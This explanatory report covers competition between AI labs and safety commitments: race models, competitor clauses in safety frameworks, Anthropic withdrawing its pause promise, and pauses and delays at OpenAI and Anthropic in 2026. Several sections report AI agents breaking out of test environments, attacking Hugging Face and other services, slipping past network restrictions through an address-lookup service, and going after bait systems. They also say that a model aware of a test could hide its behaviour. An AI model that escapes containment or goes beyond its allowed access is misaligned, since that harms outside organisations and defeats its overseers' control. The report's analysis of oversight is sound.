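A laboratory that takes costly precautions may fall behind competitors that don't. If monitoring increases the compute needed for some research by 20%, a rival that doesn't monitor can do more research on the same chips. Each laboratory may then drop precautions that it would keep if the others kept theirs.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

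A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose firms A and B know each other's capabilities, A leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, meaning that each firm values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. If A chose complete safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5, so B would lower its safety to overtake A. To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety to 0.4. B could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less to B than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it gets from A's victory. A therefore wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

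Both firms would be better off with complete safety. A would get 1 instead of 0.4, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if they agreed on this and A kept its word, B could get almost 0.8 by cheating.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. Firm A could be completely safe if its lead were 0.5, or if its lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity were only 0.2.

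The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table shows the average chance when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

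Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the leader usually has a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about where the teams stand also tends to increase the danger. A team that can see exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to respond.

Sharing information can sometimes lower the risk. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that each know only their own capability face a 56% risk. Revealing both capabilities lowers it to 42%, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win. Whether laboratories should tell each other about their progress therefore depends partly on how close their capabilities are.

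These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, while real laboratories release several AI models a year and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down.

### Later models

A race with a clear leader may be more dangerous than a close one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between countries, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drew attention to the competitor that has fallen behind. Suppose that cutting corners would raise a trailing laboratory's chance of winning from 5% to 20%, but the leader's only from 80% to 85%. The trailing laboratory has much more reason to take that risk, because careful work would probably leave it with nothing.

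The effect of competition on safety also depends on the length of the race. Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled developers who copy whichever strategy is doing best. If a developer can reach a dominant position quickly, those who ignore safety win, which harms society. In a longer race, there is enough time for carelessness to lead to setbacks. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which society would benefit if developers took more risks, so they warned against imposing the same rules in every case.

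Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries racing towards superintelligence face a problem of trust. If racing is dangerous enough, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. This is more hopeful than the two-firm example, in which firm B wants to cheat even when it is sure that firm A will be careful. Reliable inspection could solve the trust problem by itself, whereas firm B would also need to face a penalty for cheating.

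### Promises that are best to break later

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so its best policy is to announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses are there, its best policy is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

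A laboratory may benefit from promising to pause and later benefit from breaking that promise. Suppose the promise brings it $300 million in benefits today by making recruitment easier and regulators more trusting. There is a 20% chance that the condition for pausing will be met, and the pause would then cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, so the promise is worth making. But by the time the condition is met, the laboratory has already received the $300 million. If breaking the promise would cost $400 million in lost reputation, the laboratory would save $600 million by not pausing.

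The managers in this example may sincerely intend to pause when they make the promise, but their successors may be the ones who bear the losses from pausing. Job applicants can make the same calculation, and if they do, the promise attracts fewer of them. A laboratory that would pause has trouble proving it, and rivals who expect it to carry on have no reason to slow down either.

The laboratory would gain from a credible threat of punishment. If breaking the promise cost it another $700 million, for example through a forfeited deposit, it would keep the promise and collect the full $300 million in benefits for an expected cost of $200 million.

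Competition raises the cost of keeping a safety commitment. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost between $10 million and $350 million, depending largely on what the competitor did. A pause is therefore most expensive when a rival is close behind, which is also when others most want to know whether the laboratory will keep its word.

Companies can also have good reasons to change a promise, such as learning that a danger is smaller than they thought or finding a cheaper safeguard. Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when nobody has learned anything new. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the company, when it made the promise, could have predicted its reason for changing course.

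### Clauses about competitors

The three leading American laboratories have included conditions about their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks. This is more honest than making an unconditional promise they expect to break, but the conditions differ a great deal between laboratories.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a given area if a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and provide evidence that it has done so.

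OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they weigh the risk that other companies' models already pose, among other factors. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without any announcement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

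Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has looser wording. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept less security than it recommends, for example if its measures match those protecting comparable models. Google does not promise to announce such a judgement or to remain more careful than its rivals.

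Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix describes when rivals' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to do more. The strictest duties concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

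If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

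| Company | What rivals do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under published conditions |
| Google | Some offer similar models with few safeguards | Google may judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Anthropic | All are far behind, or all close rivals show strong safety | Anthropic must delay if its own precautions fall short |

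Neither duty to delay in Anthropic's appendix applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The evidence the appendix requires is also hard to get. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each of four competitors, it would have only a 41% chance of obtaining it for all four. By contrast, secrecy makes it harder for OpenAI to lower its safeguards, because its clause requires it to confirm first that a rival's are poor.

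The argument about marginal risk is correct for one company but can mislead a whole industry. Suppose one unguarded model gives criminals a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster, and each additional model adds one percentage point, because most criminals already have what they need. Five more companies could each remove their safeguards and truthfully say that they had added little risk, but together they would raise it to 15%. If the first company then repaired its model, the risk would fall by only about one point, so the company would have little reason to do it.

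Anthropic uses a similar argument about collective action to explain why it gave up its earlier, unconditional policy, including its promise to pause. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could well happen, but Anthropic acknowledges that it had not happened yet, so the company was responding to what it expected its rivals to do.

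### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for serious risks. Some testers had less than a week for its o3 model, while testing of GPT-4 had taken about six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release products before competitors did.

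OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This could be true. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a danger and are equally likely to find it on any day. They then have about an 11% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in six months. If automation makes testing ten times faster, the chance of finding it in a week rises to 69%, which is still lower than with six months of the old method. The number of days alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, and OpenAI would have to show how much its automated tests find.

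The updated framework that OpenAI published days later relies on automated tests for every model it covers. OpenAI reserves longer expert studies for cases where its safety advisers want more evidence, and promises outside testing only for some releases, "when available and feasible". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after the reports of shorter reviews. METR wrote that it tested o3 over a relatively short time before the model's release.

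Other companies also released models without first publishing a safety report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report at all, saying that it was not a frontier model.

Most of the Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and they could not show how much testing OpenAI would have done without competitors. The account is good evidence that testers had less time, but it is weaker evidence that they missed anything. OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes accept a delay. It halted some training and testing in August 2026, but that was after a public breach, when continuing would have had its own drawbacks.

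### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. The company publishes safety methods that others can use. It also attracts talented people who care about safety, and rivals who want to hire them have to match its practices.

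Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He writes that "almost without fail", other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the race model's two-firm example, safety only slows firms down. If Amodei is right, it also brings them better recruits and more customers. Suppose these restore half the speed that safety takes away. Firm A could then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without B gaining by overtaking it, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. If they restored three-fifths, A could adopt complete safety and B still wouldn't gain by overtaking. The careful firm doesn't have to benefit from safety overall, as long as safety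 slows it less than the example assumed.

Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real", and that his strategy has a drawback. Leading gives a company more influence on others, but it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead.

His evidence comes mainly from his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Recruits and customers can also reward only the safety work they can see. An applicant can read a published policy but usually can't find out whether the company investigates its alarms at night. Companies competing for applicants may therefore improve the visible parts of their safety work and neglect the rest.

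### What spread and what did not

Safety frameworks are the best example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI the second that December, and Google DeepMind the third in May 2024. According to METR, companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI have since published their own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, credits the frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

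Companies had reasons besides competition for recruits to copy Anthropic's safety policy. METR first proposed such policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges, and governments then asked for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework. Without this pressure, some of them might never have published one, and it is hard to tell how many would have copied Anthropic.

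The frameworks also differ in how much they require. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of Google's framework, concludes that it improves on the previous version but still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Safeguards against biological weapons spread quickly too. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies' tests had raised similar concerns, so the companies may have been responding to the same danger rather than to each other.

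A more recent example is access for outside evaluators. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei notes that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

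Expensive commitments have spread less widely. Few companies copied OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. Anthropic's original commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards influenced others, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level. But the exceptions to these commitments spread too. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI adopted its own competitor clause six months later.

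Companies seem most willing to copy practices that are public and take little time or compute. This pattern is rough, because nobody has systematically compared which practices spread and why. A researcher could test Amodei's claim by recording when each company adopted a practice and whether the company had recently lost recruits or customers over it, or faced a new law or a scandal.

### Asking everyone to slow down together

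By late 2026 OpenAI was also describing safety as a problem no company could solve alone. Altman told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He said publicly that emphasizing safety more would have drawbacks but be worth it, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported.

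On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits. A shared rule would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. It could also benefit a company that wanted its competitors to slow down, so support for such a rule is weak evidence of a company's motives.

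Competition law restricts deals between rivals, so laboratories may not be free to make such an agreement. Free Press Journal notes that an industry-wide slowdown could face antitrust challenges. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring. Without monitoring, each company would be in the position of firm B, which gains most by cheating when everyone else keeps the rules.

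The proposal is also unfinished. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has not specified where the first limit lies or what evidence would be enough to pass. A laboratory could therefore endorse the standard today without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

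## What became of promises to pause AI development?

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026 without having announced a pause under it. OpenAI, which had promised less, stopped part of its training twice in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their test environments.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* was built on if-then rules. If a model passed a stated level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic would stop training more capable models or delay their release until those safeguards were ready.

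The company called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers for more dangerous models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what protection a model several generations away would need.

Anthropic hoped the policy would pressure its staff to finish the safeguards, because they could not launch a model without them. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also planned to show its evidence to governments and other companies in the hope of persuading them to act too.

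The internal pressure seems to have worked. Anthropic says it developed its filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. A promise to pause can therefore be useful even if the company never has to pause, as long as the staff believe a launch depends on their work.

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic gave three reasons.

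First, the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

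The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving more attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic wrote that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

Third, some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic's example was RAND's Security Level 5.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a published list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in a few situations, which depend on how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are. In all other situations, Anthropic decides whether to pause.

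### Arguments over the change

Ambiguous thresholds are a weaker reason for dropping the promise than they seem. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, it installed the safeguards anyway, so the uncertainty did not stop it from following its own rule. Anthropic's complaint is that the uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, which is a different problem.

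Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the policy that some of the higher safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, so it could have predicted this reason for changing course. And a promise to pause is supposed to apply precisely when the safeguards for a dangerous model prove too hard to build.

Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became dangerous, governments would see the danger and help, but it learned that it could not count on this. Its promise to pause had made more sense when it expected help, because a pause would have lasted only until the help arrived. Without help, a pause might never end, and less careful companies would continue developing AI in the meantime.

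Critics can also object that Anthropic replaced the promise with goals it sets and grades itself, which it can miss without any consequence beyond embarrassment. Applicants, customers and legislators who relied on the old promise got nothing in return when Anthropic withdrew it, and they have reason to trust the next one less.

The best defence of the change is that Anthropic made it openly and before reaching the higher levels. If it had kept the old wording, it might have had to choose between stopping alone and quietly breaking its promise. It could also have written an ASL-4 standard so easy to meet that it would never have to stop. Anthropic says it considered this and rejected it because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

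It is better to change a safety commitment openly than to break it silently. When OpenAI's safety team ran short of the computing power it expected, outsiders learned of it only when staff resigned and talked to reporters. Anthropic at least announced which protection it had dropped.

Anthropic could have kept a smaller version of the promise rather than withdrawing or breaking it. For example, it could have promised to pause for three months whenever a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, while outside reviewers examined the evidence. The company could predict its losses from such a pause and would know when it would end, so keeping the promise would not depend on government help or restraint by rivals. Three months might be too short to build the missing safeguards, but it would give others time to see the problem and respond, which was one purpose of the original policy.

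### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, as it normally did for this kind of test. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

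OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down. Over the next three months, it stopped different kinds of work at different times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
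| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Announced a second pause, after another agent had escaped |
| 23 October | Resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models |

OpenAI first paused in response to the break-in, and did not cite any rule that required it to do so. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold.

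The restrictions on Astra came from OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

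The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI published a list of stricter controls and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them.

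That response is consistent with the framework if the list counts as the required specification. It also shows a weakness in the rule. OpenAI writes the specification and decides whether a given activity meets it, so it can decide how long any halt lasts.

### How Astra came to be released

OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. By then it had concluded that Astra was Critical, but in *Path to Astra* (2026) it justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, which it judged to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

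Some of the evidence concerned people who might misuse the model. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, such as separate filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

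OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby systems open to attack as bait, to see whether they would cheat as the agents in July had. Sol went after the bait in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model that recognised the bait as a test would also have left it alone.

OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features, which only a small group of testers would get at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company acknowledged that this would prevent some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

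OpenAI released Astra gradually, first to a limited set of organisations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best, so the delay had evidently not lost OpenAI the lead it was claiming.

### The second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run, an agent in a test got around the restrictions on internet access. It had access to a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August security improvements had been insufficient.

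OpenAI admitted that the escape had exposed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It had worked on those controls, among other things, during the first pause. It had ended that pause based on its own checks, which had missed a way out.

Questioning a chatbot is much less serious than attacking another company, and OpenAI had reported no other escape in the two months since July. The August measures may have prevented many more. But nobody outside the company could be sure this was the only one. Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

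This time OpenAI completely stopped running its most capable models internally. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again to look for others. This condition is better than a fixed number of weeks because the pause lasts longer if the tests find more problems. It would be better still if someone outside OpenAI decided whether the system had passed.

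The second pause ended four weeks after OpenAI announced it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then barred internet access for all training of its frontier models. Barring access is simpler than monitoring because it does not depend on noticing bad behaviour in time, though a badly built barrier can still leak.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Like an airline grounding its aircraft after discovering a fault, short pauses of this kind can fix a known problem in the company's systems. They are less suited to a danger that researchers do not yet know how to fix, which is what Anthropic's original promise covered.

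### How companies decide that a trigger has been met

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Applying words such as "many" and "hardened" takes a lot of judgement.

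OpenAI still settled the question within 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra did well on that too. In further tests by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it.

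An AI's hacking ability is easier to judge than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Testers find out the same day whether an attack on a browser works. Nobody can safely find out whether a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon, so researchers have to test parts of the process and argue about what the results imply.

When test results are uncertain, the standard of proof can matter as much as the threshold. If the threshold is 100 points on some scale of capability and the tests have a standard error of 10 points, a company that acts once it can no longer rule out the danger with 95% confidence will act at a score of about 84. A company that acts when the danger is more likely than not will wait until 100, and one that demands 95% confidence that the threshold has been passed will wait until about 116. If capability rises by five points a month, the most cautious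 company will act more than six months before the least cautious one, although all three have published the same threshold. Halving the tests' standard error would halve that gap.

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both used the most cautious standard. A framework can require this by making the company show that a model is below the threshold, instead of waiting for someone to show that it is above.

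Anthropic's threshold for AI research raises a further difficulty because it depends partly on a forecast. The threshold is met if the company either observes AI greatly speeding up AI progress or expects it to do so. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

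METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. It also found that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help others accelerate.

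METR's estimate and Anthropic's declaration can both be right. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply on observed evidence, but anyone who expected slightly better models next year would expect it to apply then.

A trigger based on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which is valuable when safeguards take months to build. But it relies on the company's own forecast. A manager who wants to avoid the consequences can forecast slower progress, and nobody can prove the forecast wrong until later. Anthropic did not do this in November, when it declared the threshold met. However, the declaration had milder consequences than it would have had under the 2023 policy, because crossing a threshold no longer obliges the company to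 pause by itself.

### Rival laboratories call for slower development

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

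He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they are. He was not asking anyone to stop training. Anthropic committed to only the first of his three proposed steps, embedded evaluators. Limits on the speed of progress would need industry-wide agreement, some forms of which would need government support.

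OpenAI's chief executive also called for a slowdown, so by late September the heads of two leading rival companies had publicly supported one. After meeting the Chinese president that week, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

AI companies kept releasing new models rapidly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks.

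The number of releases is weak evidence that the companies were hypocritical. They had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and several releases can be versions of one underlying model. Amodei had also made most of his plan conditional on others joining in, so a new model from Anthropic did not contradict what he had written. The releases do show that the public statements had not produced a visible slowdown within two months. The start dates of the companies' largest training runs, and the computing power used for them, would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish either.

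### Anthropic's steps in November

Amodei went further in November, in the second part of his essay. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. But he wanted development to slow during what he called the most treacherous part of the journey, and he announced several measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals.

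Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, and it was moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company in close competition, but it is short compared with Amodei's own aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and gaining one year would take almost nine such delays. The delay may also slow the next model by less than six weeks if Anthropic can use the time to prepare better data or improve its methods.

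The 14-day wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei proposed that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference matters a great deal if the cycle is short. The table shows how many models a laboratory could build in a year if each takes 90 days and work cannot begin until the previous model is allowed to help.

| Wait before a new model may help | Length of each cycle | Models per year |
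|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2.0 |

The voluntary wait slows this laboratory by about an eighth, while the longest legal wait would halve its speed. Anthropic understandably chose the shorter wait on its own, since its rivals have not promised to wait at all, whereas a law would bind them too.

Anthropic said when it announced these steps that most of them are not permanent commitments. It never carried out the pause of unlimited length that it promised in 2023, but in 2026 it did delay its work for a limited time, while promising little about the future. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether it needs a law, therefore cannot count on Anthropic to delay work on its next model.

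### Would an earlier pause have been better?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have made good use of the time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models show these behaviours, so researchers can learn far more from a month of studying them.

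This is a good argument about technical research. If a month of safety research in 2023 was worth a tenth of a month today, a six-month pause would have gained about 18 days of today's research.

But the letter called for more than research. Laboratories were to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, and governments were to set up capable regulators, systems for auditing AI and rules about who pays for the harm AI causes. This work can be done without a model that can hack or deceive, because it depends on officials, laws and negotiations, which take about as long whether the models are weak or strong.

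Six months gained in 2023 would have been as useful for work of that kind as six months gained now. If laboratories had stopped for half a year and never made up the time, they would have built the agents of July 2026 in January 2027, and governments would have had six more months to prepare. The pause would also have cost less, because AI companies had far fewer customers then. This part of the letter looks better in hindsight, given Anthropic's complaint that governments acted too slowly.

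One serious objection is that governments might have done nothing with the extra months, since few people felt any urgency before models became dangerous. Another is that laboratories would probably have made up some of the time. Chips would have continued to improve during the pause, and researchers could have kept planning, so the next models might have arrived three months late instead of six.

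The events of 2026 support the case for a late pause in one respect. OpenAI stopped important work within days, and it knew what to fix because it had seen its agents break out. A pause in 2023 could not have targeted that weakness. Anthropic's delay likewise came when the company could point to signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

On the other hand, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked other organisations. That attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. If Amodei is right about what a more capable group of agents could do, a company that waits for the next incident would pause too late. The late pauses so far have also lasted weeks, and each company chose its own dates. Nobody has yet shown that several laboratories can stop together, or that one can stay stopped for the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference.

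## What arrangements keep a precaution funded?

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait at any time, and OpenAI decides for itself when to end a pause. In other fields, governments have made precautions harder to drop, for example by setting the amount of funding in law or by putting the money where its owner cannot easily withdraw it.

### Dutch flood defences

In 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The country has built and maintained large flood defences ever since. In 2012 the Delta Act gave the work its own fund and official, the Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme of projects every year.

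Dutch national taxes finance the Delta Fund, which has received roughly €1.5 billion a year in recent budgets. Regional water boards, which levy their own taxes, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes they manage. The government plans the spending more than a decade ahead and pays for projects as they become ready, without waiting for a disaster.

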